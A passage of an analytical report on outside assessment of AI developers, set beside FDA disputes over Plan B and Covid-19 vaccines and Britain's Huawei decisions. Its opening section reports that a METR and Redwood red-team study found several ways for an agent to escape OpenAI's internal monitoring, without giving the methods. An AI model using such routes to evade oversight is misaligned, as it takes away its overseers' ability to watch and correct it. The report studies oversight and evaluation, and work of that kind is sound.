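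The review also shows how much an outside assessment depends on access to unpublished material. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by how much alarming information the August report contained. He called it a "moderately positive update", on the assumption that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. To its credit, Anthropic let a critical reviewer see unflattering material, but a careful reader of the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. By the end of November, according to Johnson, Anthropic had evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company with "employee-like access".

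### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October, eleven days after withholding GPT-6.1, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, adding that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

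The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including security details that an attacker could use, and well-meaning researchers can mishandle them. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage others, because an employee who does not know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell METR as little as possible.

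OpenAI gave researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, deep access to test its agent monitoring system for three weeks. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), which METR published on 22 October, reported several ways for an agent to escape that monitoring. The researchers examined the system as it stood in July, so their report cannot show whether employees became more guarded after October.

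OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 began with concerns its researchers raised during internal testing. If researchers become less willing to report such problems, OpenAI may release the next flawed model without knowing about the flaw, and the launch will look ordinary to outsiders.

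## Plan B: ten years of political delay at the US drug regulator

In 2003 the company that made Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let it sell the drug without a prescription. Almost all the FDA scientists who reviewed the request thought this would be safe for women of any age. The agency did not fully agree until 2013, after a federal judge had twice ruled that its restrictions were politically motivated. Outsiders know far more about this dispute than about the 2026 disputes, because the FDA had a legal standard, dozens of comparable decisions on file and officials who later testified under oath.

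Plan B contains a hormone found in some birth control pills. It can cut the risk of pregnancy by 89% if a woman takes it within 72 hours of sex, but it works best in the first 24, so waiting to see a doctor can make it less effective. The FDA approved it as a prescription drug in 1999. US law requires a prescription only for drugs that people cannot use safely without medical supervision, so the remaining question was whether buyers could use Plan B correctly by following the label. Politicians wanted to hold the drug back, whereas in the Covid-19 vaccine reviews of 2020 they wanted faster approval.

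The reviewers held to their view for a decade, while the rule changed several times.

| Date | Sale without a prescription | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2004 | Not allowed | The acting head of the FDA's drug centre overrode the reviewers |
| August 2005 | Not allowed | The commissioner postponed a decision |
| August 2006 | From age 18 | The FDA acted during a Senate fight over its next commissioner |
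| March 2009 | From age 17 | A court ordered it |
| December 2011 | From age 17 | The health secretary overruled the commissioner |
| June 2013 | No age limit | The FDA complied with a second court order |

### The refusal of May 2004

The company submitted one study of whether people understood the label and another of whether 585 participants used the pills correctly. On 16 December 2003, the FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 for over-the-counter sale. They also voted 27 to 1 that the results applied to the general population, including adolescents.

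In *Tummino v. Torti* (2009), the first of his two rulings against the FDA, federal judge Edward Korman found that the commissioner, Mark McClellan, discussed the application with a White House policy adviser on the day it arrived. McClellan's office also put people on one of the two advisory committees to achieve a "balance of opinion". An FDA official testified that many of the office's candidates were active in the anti-abortion movement. The advisers still voted overwhelmingly for the drug. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, 49 conservative members of Congress urged President George W. Bush in January 2004 to deny the application, mainly because they worried about teenagers using the drug.

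On 15 January, before the reviewers had finished their work, Steven Galson, acting director of the FDA's drug centre, told them that the commissioner's office recommended refusal. The reviewers gathered more data on adolescents and recommended approval anyway, but on 6 May Galson signed a letter refusing it. He wrote that the company had not shown that girls under 16 could use Plan B safely on their own.

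### How the GAO compared Plan B with other drugs

Members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for them, to find out what had happened. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2005) compared Plan B with the other 67 applications to move a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale that the FDA had decided from 1994 to 2004. Refusals were not rare, as the FDA had sent refusal letters for 14 of the 68 applications and later approved eight of those drugs. GAO focused on how the FDA had reached its decision on Plan B and found four unusual features.

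1. The two office directors who would normally have signed the letter disagreed with it, as did the director above them, so Galson signed it himself. The FDA had issued 94 letters on the 68 applications, and this was the only one that the head of the drug centre had signed.
2. Senior managers were more involved than in any other switch, and told the reviewers early on that the decision would not be theirs.
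3. Officials disagreed about when the agency had made up its mind. Several said that managers had told them of the refusal months before the reviews were complete. Galson said he decided in the last few weeks, though he had been "90 percent sure" in January.
4. Galson's reasoning was new. He argued that younger girls are less mature, so evidence about older ones could not show how they would behave. The FDA had often applied such evidence to younger adolescents, and Galson agreed that no earlier refusal of this kind had rested on cognitive development.

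Advisory committees had considered 23 of the 68 applications. Plan B was the only one the FDA refused after its advisers recommended approval. The FDA had gone against their advice in one other case, the painkiller Aleve, which it approved only after the manufacturer made changes to meet the advisers' objections.

Each of these features could have an innocent explanation, since managers sometimes overrule their staff and scientists sometimes think of new objections. But anyone who offers one must also explain why none of the other 67 applications needed the same treatment. Outsiders can compare the applications from the records, without knowing what any official was thinking. The GAO did not examine the FDA's contacts with the White House or the rest of the government, and did not claim that the refusal was political. Nobody can yet make a similar comparison for federal reviews of AI models,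 because there have been few reviews and the government has not published its standard.

The GAO's method depends on choosing the right cases to compare. The FDA replied that senior officials often take part in controversial decisions, citing thalidomide for leprosy in 1998 and the abortion pill mifepristone in 2000. With thalidomide, the head of the drug centre had even overruled the reviewers. The GAO correctly answered that neither was an over-the-counter switch, but Plan B was the only contraceptive among the 68 applications, so the GAO had no equally sensitive switch to compare it with. Among controversial drugs in general, the signature and the senior managers' involvement look less unusual. Controversy explains less well why Galson emailed a colleague on 2 May, four days before the refusal, asking for help with wording on adolescent development to support his decision.

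Evidence of motive emerged later, in a lawsuit that supporters of wider access filed in January 2005. A court can look beyond an agency's own file if there is a strong showing of bad faith, and a magistrate judge counted the GAO's findings among the signs of it. One official testified that Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA manager, had told her that refusal was the only way to "appease" the administration's constituents. John Jenkins, who ran the Office of New Drugs, testified that Galson had said he felt he had no choice and might lose his job if he disagreed. These are colleagues' accounts of private conversations, and Galson told the GAO that nobody had directed his decision. Korman found the testimony convincing, partly because the FDA produced nothing to rebut it.

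### Resignations and a partial approval

In July 2004 the company asked to sell Plan B without a prescription to women aged 16 and over. By January 2005 Galson was ready to approve non-prescription sales to women aged 17 and over. The acting commissioner, Lester Crawford, later testified that he had agreed with Galson, but he took the decision away from him, and work on the application stopped for seven months. Senators Hillary Clinton and Patty Murray blocked Crawford's confirmation as commissioner until the health secretary promised an answer by 1 September.

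The Senate confirmed Crawford in July. In late August he announced that the science supported sale to anyone 17 or older, but that the FDA first needed public comment on whether it could enforce an age limit. Susan Wood, who directed the FDA's Office of Women's Health, resigned within days. Frank Davidoff, one of the outside advisers, resigned in October.

The FDA received about 47,000 comments and decided it did not need a new rule. By then Crawford had left, and the Senate was considering Andrew von Eschenbach as his successor. On 31 July 2006, the day before von Eschenbach's hearing, the agency announced that it could approve sales to women of 18 and over within weeks. Days earlier, its lawyer had told Korman that federal law contained no "behind the counter option" for such a sale. The FDA approved the sales on 24 August.

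Von Eschenbach chose 18 over 17 because shops already checked for that age when selling other products. Korman ruled in March 2009 that this reason "lacks all credibility", since a pharmacist can read either age on an identity card. He gave the FDA 30 days to let 17-year-olds buy Plan B and ordered it to reconsider the restrictions on everyone else.

### The overruling of December 2011

The FDA took almost three years to reconsider. In the meantime, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the court to hold the agency in contempt, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *CRR Blasts Health and Human Services Secretary's Intervention to Block FDA Approval*. In February 2011 Teva, which now owned the drug, applied to sell a single-pill version, Plan B One-Step, without restrictions.

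This time the FDA's leadership agreed with its reviewers. In *Statement from FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, M.D. on Plan B One-Step*, issued on 7 December, Hamburg (2011) said she had examined the data herself and found the drug safe and effective without a prescription for all females who could become pregnant. She added that the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, disagreed and had ordered her to refuse the application.

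Sebelius published her own reasons the same day. SCVNews' *HHS Secretary on Denial of Over-the-Counter Morning-After Pill for Girls Under 17* (2011) printed her statement alongside the finding. SIECUS's *HHS Secretary Kathleen Sebelius Refuses to Remove Emergency Contraception Age Restrictions* reported that 14 senators asked her for the scientific data behind her decision.

### The argument about younger girls

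Galson and Sebelius both argued that the company had too little evidence about the youngest girls who might buy the drug. This was a serious objection in 2004, because only 29 of the 585 participants in the company's study were aged 14 to 16, and none was younger. Galson feared that easy access might lead impulsive young adolescents to take more sexual risks. One reviewer, one of the outside advisers and the head of the FDA's paediatric office shared some of his doubts about the data.

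The study's results on correct use were also weaker than they looked. Among those who reported back, 18 of the 22 girls aged 16 or under took the second pill at the right time (82%), compared with 36 of the 46 older participants (78%). If one fewer girl had done so, the younger group's rate would have been lower than the older group's.

The reviewers therefore also relied on five other studies with more than 11,000 participants, over 1,000 of them aged 16 or younger. They concluded that easier access did not lead to more unprotected sex or sexually transmitted disease. Galson objected that some participants had received more guidance than a shopper would. The reviewers replied that in two of the studies, with nearly 10,000 participants combined, the guidance had only summarised the leaflet in the packet.

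In 2009 Korman accepted that considering adolescents' development might be rational, but found that the FDA's interest in it had come from political pressure. He left the question of 11- and 12-year-olds to the agency's scientists. By 2011 they had answered it, and Sebelius had rejected their answer. She pointed out that about 10% of girls can become pregnant by age 11.1, and that Teva's studies did not cover every age. President Obama supported her, saying that a 10- or 11-year-old should not be able to buy the drug "alongside bubble gum or batteries".

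In *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013), Korman rejected this reasoning. Sebelius had faulted Teva for lacking data that the FDA had excused it from collecting. The agency had told the company that it did not have to recruit a set number of 11- to 13-year-olds, because so few girls of that age need the drug. The FDA also allowed over-the-counter sale of the heartburn drug Prilosec and the diet pill Alli, though it had approved neither for under-18s, and relied on the label to warn them. And concern about 11-year-olds did not explain why 15-year-olds needed a prescription.

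The objection was reasonable in 2004 about the youngest girls. It did not justify making adult women wait another two years, and it was much weaker by 2011, when the FDA had better studies and its own specialists were satisfied.

Korman struck down the restrictions as arbitrary and capricious. He called Sebelius's intervention "politically motivated" (FDA Law Blog, *Federal Court Orders FDA to Approve OTC Emergency Contraception Without Restrictions*, 2013). In June 2013 the FDA approved Plan B One-Step without age limits. It then declined to pursue an appeal (Fisher, *Tummino v. Von Eschenbach*, 2022).

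### Which episode did more harm to trust

The 2004 refusal probably did more harm to trust in the FDA, because the agency presented it as its own scientific finding. According to his colleagues, Galson had felt unable to decide otherwise. He planned to acknowledge publicly that his staff disagreed, which would show outsiders that the FDA was divided but not that he had felt constrained. A comment in draft minutes from that May noted that his refusal to rely on data from older women was inconsistent with the agency's treatment of other contraceptives. Someone deleted the comment, and Korman could not establish why.

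In 2011 outsiders could reject Sebelius's decision and still believe the FDA's finding. The Guttmacher Institute's *HHS Secretary Kathleen Sebelius Overrides FDA Decision*, for example, cited Hamburg's conclusion against Sebelius. The institute supported wider access, so its confidence in the FDA is weak evidence of how sceptics saw the agency. The open disagreement also helped the court. The first lawsuit depended on testimony about private meetings and took more than four years to produce a ruling. The second ruling came 16 months after Sebelius's order, although it built on evidence from the first lawsuit.

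There is some direct evidence of lost trust after 2004. Wood testified that, when she resigned, Woodcock worried that the handling of Plan B could damage her own credibility. The plaintiffs later argued that the FDA "cannot be trusted to conduct a fair assessment of the scientific evidence". Korman sent the matter back to the agency in 2009 partly because it was about to have new leaders. In 2013 he refused to defer to Sebelius's decision but relied heavily on the work of FDA scientists. This evidence all comes from people involved in the dispute and doesn't measure what the wider public thought.

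Sebelius's order did a different kind of damage because drug companies could no longer assume that convincing the FDA's scientists would be enough to win approval, however much they trusted the scientists' findings. It was the first time a cabinet member had publicly overruled the agency, according to a *New York Times* report that Korman quotes.

Five days after Hamburg's statement contradicted the government's decision, the FDA was again giving scientific reasons for a decision that politicians had made. It denied a petition, which advocates had first filed in 2001, for wider access to the original two-pill Plan B. Sebelius's order left the agency no choice, but instead of saying so, it wrote ten pages asking for more data on girls under 17. It left out a study it had already considered, in which more than 1,000 adolescents had shown that they understood the label of a two-pill product.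 Korman called the request a pretext, because the FDA would have had to refuse even if the petitioners had supplied the data.

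## The Covid-19 vaccines of 2020: pressure to approve before an election

In 2020 the White House wanted the FDA to move faster, the reverse of what politicians had wanted with Plan B. President Trump said publicly that he hoped for a Covid-19 vaccine before the election on 3 November. The FDA authorised the first one on 11 December, after its staff had published a safety standard that made an earlier date almost impossible. Pollsters asked Americans about the vaccines several times that year, so the evidence about public trust is better here than in the Plan B dispute or the AI cases.

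### Emergency use authorisation

In a public health emergency, the FDA can authorize an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, if no adequate approved alternative exists. According to *Why were the COVID-19 vaccines authorized on an emergency basis*, regulators normally need only conclude that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks.

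Congress set this standard low because waiting for proof can also lead to deaths. But a low standard makes pressure hard to detect, because an official who gives in to the White House can sign the same authorisation as one who honestly takes a generous view of weak data.

### Hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma

On 28 March the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with Covid-19. Nine days earlier Trump had said it "could be a game changer", and he later cited a French study of only 36 patients. According to the Democratic majority of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which investigated the episode in 2022, later evidence suggested that the drug did not help and showed that it could disturb the heart's rhythm. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June.

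Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, kept pushing for the drug. His aide Steven Hatfill drafted a new request, chose a Detroit hospital group to submit it, and told a doctor there never to mention the White House together with his name. The FDA refused the request in August. It had corrected its finding and stood by the correction, but only after endorsing a drug that the president had promoted on very little evidence.

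The next treatment was convalescent plasma, the antibody-carrying part of blood from people who have recovered. The FDA was ready to authorise it in mid-August, but officials at the National Institutes of Health thought the data were too weak. Trump wanted it authorised by 21 August, before the Republican convention. On 22 August he accused the "deep state" at the FDA of stalling, and the agency authorised the treatment the next day, a day before the convention opened.

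At a press conference with Trump, the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said that plasma would have saved 35 of 100 people sick with Covid-19. The figure came from a comparison in which survival was 35% better, in relative terms, among patients who received plasma rich in antibodies than among those who received plasma with fewer antibodies. If 10 in 100 patients would otherwise die, a 35% relative reduction in deaths would save three or four. PolitiFact's *5 things to know about convalescent blood plasma* put the real benefit at about three to five in 100.

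Hahn corrected himself the following evening. PBS NewsHour's *FDA chief apologizes for overstating plasma effect on coronavirus* (2020) quotes him admitting that the criticism was "entirely justified". He later testified that he had not cleared the apology with the administration. Trump and the health secretary, Alex Azar, had made similar claims at the same event and never corrected them.

Some FDA scientists had supported authorising plasma before Trump's deadline, so the agency may have reached its finding independently. But it announced the authorisation on the eve of a party convention and exaggerated the benefit tenfold, which gave outsiders good reason to doubt its independence.

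### The companies' pledge

In both cases a government office had asked the FDA for the authorisation. The vaccines were different because the companies held the trial data. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines Explained* states that manufacturers decide whether and when to apply. If no company applied before the election, the White House would have no application to press the FDA to approve.

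On 8 September the chief executives of nine companies promised to seek approval or emergency authorisation only "after demonstrating safety and efficacy through a Phase 3 clinical study". Phase 3 is the large final stage of testing, in which researchers compare people who get the vaccine with people who do not. Dyer's *Covid-19* lists the companies as AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi.

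The pledge did not specify how much evidence would demonstrate safety, so a company could have claimed to keep it after a few weeks of encouraging results. It was valuable mostly because all the leading companies made it together. None of them had to fear losing the market to a rival by being cautious, and any company that broke the pledge would have done so publicly. They also had a commercial reason to be careful, since a vaccine that people distrust is hard to sell.

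Two days later, eight senior FDA directors warned in *USA Today* that political interference, real or perceived, could destroy the agency's credibility.

### The two-month rule

The FDA supplied the detail that the pledge lacked. It asked for a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose, meaning that at least half of the vaccinated people in the trial had to be observed for that long. It also asked for safety data on well over 3,000 vaccine recipients, followed for at least one month. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry backs clear FDA standards for COVID vaccine authorization* (2020) reports a third condition, at least five severe cases of Covid-19 in the placebo group, which would help show whether the vaccine made the illness worse in people who caught it anyway.

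Hahn testified that the FDA chose a two-month follow-up period after reviewing the scientific literature and its own experience of when side effects appear. It had told the companies about the requirement informally over the summer, while they were designing their trials, and in September it sent formal guidance to the White House for approval. The leading vaccines required two doses several weeks apart, so it was clear that the rule would push authorisation past the election.

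*How the F.D.A. Stood Up to the President* (Kaplan, LaFraniere and colleagues, 2020) reports that Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, called Hahn on 23 September and told him to drop the guidance, saying it was unnecessary and would cause delay. That evening Trump called the guidance "a political move" that the White House might or might not approve. An administration official told the reporters that Meadows was only worried that a change in the middle of the trials would confuse the companies. That is hard to believe if the companies had known of the rule since the summer.

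Officials who dislike a president could choose a safety rule for its political effect, as Trump suspected the FDA had done. The best evidence against his suspicion is that the FDA settled on the two-month rule before anyone had trial results and applied it to every company. The World Health Organization was proposing to ask for even more safety data. Trump would have had a much stronger case if the FDA had first announced the rule in late October, with successful trial results awaiting review.

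### How the standard became public

By late September FDA scientists feared that the White House would never release the guidance. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, complained to Hahn that the ambiguity was causing more trouble than either decision would. Hahn refused to soften the text, partly because he expected any change to leak and reduce confidence further.

The staff found another way to publish the guidance. The FDA publishes briefing papers before meetings of its outside vaccine advisers, who were due to meet on 22 October. Staff put a condensed version of the guidance in an appendix to those papers, reordered the paragraphs and called it a summary of advice already given to companies. They posted it on 6 October, more than two weeks before the meeting instead of the usual few days. According to Kaplan and colleagues, the White House had about an hour's notice.

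The White House approved the formal guidance later that day. By then it had little to gain from blocking it, because the standard was already public. AFP's *US agency wants 2 months safety data before approving COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) reported that Trump still complained on Twitter of "another political hit job". Johnson & Johnson and Merck had called for the guidance to be released, and the biotech industry's trade group had asked Azar in a public letter to publish it, although some White House officials had argued privately that industry opposed it.

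The staff relied on the FDA's existing practice of publishing papers for its advisers, so they did not have to leak anything or defy a direct order. A company's safety team, or the government testers who evaluate AI models, would need a similar regular way to publish.

### Authorisation and the last day

Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine was more than 90% effective, and applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had the required follow-up data. Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December. *White House demands to know how UK approved vaccine before FDA* (2020) reports that Meadows summoned Hahn that week to explain why the United States would not be first.

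The advisers met in public on 10 December and voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention. That evening Hahn told Meadows that the FDA had decided to go ahead.

The next morning Trump called the FDA a "big, old, slow turtle" and told Hahn to get the vaccines out "NOW". Meadows then told Hahn to submit his resignation if the agency did not clear the vaccine by the end of the day, according to a *Washington Post* report carried in Anchorage Daily News' *White House orders FDA chief to authorize Pfizer vaccine Friday* (2020). In Bloomberg's *Meadows Suggested Hahn's Job in Danger Over Vaccine*, Hahn called this "an untrue representation" of the conversation. He was less definite when he testified to the subcommittee. He said Meadows had made a "truncated statement" that might have been about Hahn's position, and had hung up when asked to clarify.

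The FDA had planned to issue the authorisation on Saturday morning but issued it on Friday night. The pressure therefore sped up the authorisation by a few hours but did not change the finding, which the FDA had reached the evening before. But the public heard about the threat on 11 December, and the messages between Hahn and Meadows did not become public until 2022. Pink Sheet's *Trump's last minute push for faster COVID-19 vaccine could jeopardize uptake* (2020) reported experts' fears that people would distrust the authorisation whatever its merits. Moncef Slaoui, who led the government's own programme to speed up the vaccines, said the pressure was "not helpful".

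### The cost of waiting

The White House objected that the rule could unreasonably delay the vaccines, as the Associated Press (2020) reported. By December, Covid-19 was killing thousands of Americans each day, and ABC News reported in *FDA Commissioner Hahn denies reports he was threatened with firing* (2020) that the day of the authorisation was the deadliest of the pandemic up to then. Any avoidable delay almost certainly caused additional deaths.

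That number depends first on how long a delay the two-month rule caused. Pfizer applied eleven days after its announcement. The rule may also have removed any reason to hurry before then. Pfizer's chief executive had talked of results by late October, and if the company had applied as soon as it had them, the FDA could have started its review three or four weeks earlier. The review took another three weeks, and Britain finished nine days sooner, so the rule caused only part of the wait.

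One defence of the rule is that a distrusted vaccine would have saved fewer people. In a survey by KFF (2020), a health research organisation, only 42% of adults said they would want a free, FDA-approved vaccine if it came out before the election. This defence is weaker for the first few weeks, when the companies could supply doses for far less than 42% of the population. Distrust would have mattered later, once supply caught up.

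The better defence of the rule is that it made the vaccines safer. The government was about to offer them to hundreds of millions of healthy people, and a serious side effect that emerged in the second month would have harmed many of them and discredited the other vaccines too. Reducing that risk was a reasonable justification for a delay of three or four weeks. But the delay was still harmful, and the FDA's supporters tended to discuss the rule as though it would hurt only the president's election campaign.

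### What the polls measured

Pew Research Center asked large national samples three times in 2020 whether they would get a vaccine if one were available that day. KFF asked a smaller sample directly about political pressure. According to Mediaite's *Most Americans Worry Trump Will Rush Out Unsafe Coronavirus Vaccine*, KFF asked people how worried they were that the FDA would rush to approve a vaccine before establishing that it was safe and effective, "due to political pressure from the Trump Administration".

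| Survey | Dates in 2020 | Adults surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 29 April to 5 May | 10,957 | 72% would definitely or probably get a vaccine |
| KFF | 28 August to 3 September | 1,199 | 62% very or somewhat worried about a rushed approval |
| Pew | 8 to 13 September | 10,093 | 51% would definitely or probably get a vaccine |
| Pew | 18 to 29 November | 12,648 | 60% would definitely or probably get a vaccine |

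Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Now Divided Over Whether To Get COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) found that 78% of respondents were more concerned that approval would move too fast, and 20% that it would move too slowly. Trump was pressing for fast approval, but even among Republicans, 69% were more worried about haste.

The 21-point fall between May and September fits the view that political pressure damaged trust. The KFF interviews began five days after the plasma announcement, and 39% of respondents thought the FDA paid too much attention to politics when it reviewed treatments. But KFF's question mentioned the political pressure, and some respondents who had never thought about it may have agreed that it sounded worrying.

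Only 35% of Republicans told KFF they were worried about a politically rushed approval, compared with 85% of Democrats. Yet 60% of Republicans said they would not get a vaccine released before the election, a larger share than among Democrats, so much of their reluctance must have had other causes. In Pew's September survey, people who did not plan to get a vaccine mostly cited side effects and doubts about how well it would work. Political pressure can cause those worries, but so can the ordinary uncertainty of a new vaccine, and one company had briefly paused its trial that month over a possible side effect.

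### Whether the public standard restored trust

Funk and Tyson (2020), in *Intent to Get a COVID-19 Vaccine Rises to 60%*, found that willingness to be vaccinated rose by nine points between September and November. The share of people with at least a fair amount of confidence in the development process rose from 65% to 75%. The commitments that the companies and the FDA's staff made in between may have contributed to these increases, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

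The polls cannot establish that. Two vaccine trials had just reported more than 90% efficacy, far above the 50% that the FDA required, and results that good would have raised confidence under almost any rules. The election had also passed without a rushed approval, and rising infections gave people more reason to want protection. A survey taken just after 6 October and repeated just before 9 November would have helped to separate the effect of the standard from the effect of the results. Pew's September survey is also a poor baseline for the pledge, because interviews began on the day the companies announced it. The November survey ended before Meadows's call, so it cannot show whether the threat undid any of the gain.

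The evidence that the public standard protected the FDA's independence is stronger than the evidence that it helped public trust. The White House wanted a vaccine before the election and held up the guidance for weeks, but it did not get a looser rule. Once the standard was public, any journalist could have seen that an early authorisation breached it. The FDA had no comparable standard when it authorised hydroxychloroquine and plasma.

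This may well have helped trust too, since people who believed that officials had picked the date would hardly have been reassured by the trial results. But willingness to be vaccinated recovered only partly. In November it was still 12 points below its May level, and 21% of adults were fairly certain that no further information would change their minds.

### US vaccine regulation since 2020

The gains did not last. When the subcommittee published its evidence in August 2022, Bloomberg Law's *Trump Covid Report Stirs Calls for FDA to Rebuild Public Trust* (2022) described public trust in the FDA as historically low.

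In 2025 a new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines, replaced many of the people and committees that had upheld the 2020 standard. Marks resigned under pressure in March, accusing Kennedy of wanting staff to confirm misinformation. In June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on who should get which vaccines. In August the FDA ended the remaining emergency authorisations for Covid-19 vaccines and limited its approvals to people aged 65 and over and younger people at high risk. That limit was scientifically respectable, and several European countries had similar policies. But with Kennedy in charge, outsiders found it harder than in 2020 to tell whether the FDA's scientists would have reached the same view on their own.

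Companies also became less sure that the FDA would keep to standards it had already discussed with them. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine because it objected to the older vaccine Moderna had used for comparison in its trial. Moderna said the agency had earlier told the company that the comparison was acceptable. About a week later the FDA agreed to review the application.

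## Huawei and ZTE: security findings and trade bargaining in telecoms

In January 2020 the British government decided that telecoms companies could use equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, in part of their 5G networks. In July it banned them from buying more and ordered them to remove the Huawei equipment they already had by the end of 2027. The US government had spent months pressing for a ban, but Britain's cybersecurity agency also had a new technical reason for one, because a US sanction in May had cut Huawei off from the chips it used. In 2018 the United States had nearly put ZTE, a smaller Chinese competitor, out of business with an export ban, then lifted the ban during President Trump's trade negotiations with China.

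### The evaluation centre in Banbury

Huawei entered the British market in 2003, and officials considered it a higher risk from the start. They assumed the Chinese state could force the company to hide a backdoor in its products, though they had no specific evidence that this had happened in Britain. Since 2010, engineers at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, have examined those products, including their source code. Huawei owns the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, directs its work.

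An Oversight Board, which the NCSC's chief executive chairs with a Huawei executive as deputy, reports on the centre each year. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report*, the board concluded that Britain had "sufficiently mitigated" any risks to national security. Two years later, in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, it could provide "only limited assurance" because the centre had found problems in the way Huawei developed its products. In 2019 the board reported "no material progress" on those problems and described new ones. It again found no material progress in 2020, although Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* notes that the centre's own skills had improved and that auditors had no major concern about its independence from Huawei's headquarters.

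"Limited assurance" meant that the board could not be confident of managing the risks in the long term, not that anyone had found a backdoor. Li and Soo reported in 2019 that the board did not blame the defects on the Chinese state. Ciaran Martin, who ran the NCSC, told MPs that Huawei's security practice was objectively worse than its main competitor's, but that poor engineering was not direct evidence of deliberate sabotage.

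The board's verdicts became harsher even though Huawei owned the centre and had a seat on the board, which is good evidence that the company did not control them. Huawei could reasonably complain, however, that no other supplier faced this kind of inspection, so the public could not compare Huawei's faults with those of Ericsson or Nokia in the same detail.

### The 35% cap

On 28 January 2020 the government adopted the NCSC's advice on "high-risk vendors", a category that included Huawei. Operators had to keep such vendors' equipment out of the network core, where software handles the most sensitive functions, and away from sensitive sites. In the access network, which connects phones to the core, operators could use it for at most 35% of base stations and 35% of traffic.

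The NCSC described the 35% figure as a judgement, not a scientific calculation. The agency wanted to stop Britain from depending on Huawei while leaving each operator with two suppliers. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020) records one expert's view that the figure was conveniently close to Huawei's existing market share. BT nevertheless expected to spend £500 million to comply.

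The NCSC told the committee that it could not justify excluding Huawei completely on cybersecurity grounds alone. Only three companies supplied most of Britain's mobile access equipment, and if Huawei were excluded, a fault in one of the remaining two companies' products would disable more of the network. In 2019, another parliamentary committee had found no technical grounds for a total ban but accepted that there might be geopolitical or ethical ones, according to Computer Weekly's *No technical grounds to ban Huawei, DCMS told*.

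US officials disagreed with the NCSC's technical analysis, arguing that 5G moves sensitive functions towards the edge of the network, so keeping Huawei out of the core would protect less than the NCSC believed. The NCSC replied that operators could still separate those functions. It also pointed out that the governments that had completely excluded Chinese suppliers had published no technical detail to support their decisions. Outsiders could therefore check the British argument more easily than the American one.

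The United States also applied political pressure. Forty-two US lawmakers wrote to British MPs urging a reversal, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo suggested that Britain "relook" at its decision, and another official warned that the decision would threaten intelligence sharing. The British government kept to the January policy for four months.

### How the US chip rule changed the facts

The first US sanction on Huawei did not change the NCSC's advice. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it controlled US technology. Most products containing no more than 25% US technology were exempt. Huawei had also stockpiled parts and could design its own replacements for American ones. According to its published analysis, the NCSC thought at the end of the year that it could still manage the risk.

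On 15 May 2020 the department extended the sanction to chips that Huawei designed itself. A factory anywhere in the world now needed a US licence to make one for Huawei if it used equipment derived from controlled US technology, however little of that technology the chip contained. US technology was so common in chipmaking tools that the NCSC could not see how any factory could lawfully supply these chips.

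The agency considered four possible outcomes:

1. Huawei could ignore the rule. It said it would not, and Britain would not have accepted the equipment.
2. Huawei could use general-purpose chips from other companies. It would have to redesign its products around them, and the problems already found in Banbury gave the NCSC little confidence that it could do this safely.
3. Huawei or a partner could build new chips almost without US technology. That would normally take decades, and HCSEC would have to examine the unfamiliar tools as well as the products.
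4. The United States could relax the rule, which the NCSC thought unlikely.

The rule also interfered with the inspections. HCSEC belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was also on the Entity List, so Huawei might not be able to send its own evaluation centre the designs it needed to examine. The NCSC was trying to solve this by moving HCSEC into a separate company.

In January the agency was assessing equipment that its engineers knew well, but by July it had to decide about equipment that Huawei had not yet designed. Its new view, that it might be impossible to gain confidence in that equipment, was reasonable and consistent with its January advice, which had already listed the US sanctions as a possible threat to the reliability of Huawei's products.

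The NCSC had to make this judgement without knowing how many chips Huawei had stockpiled. It estimated that supplies would suffer within three to twelve months. Huawei's Victor Zhang told MPs that the effects would take a long time to evaluate, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The company also offered to set aside enough equipment to supply two British operators for five years. The NCSC decided not to wait, because operators were making long-term purchases based on advice the agency no longer believed.

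### Where ministers went further than the advice

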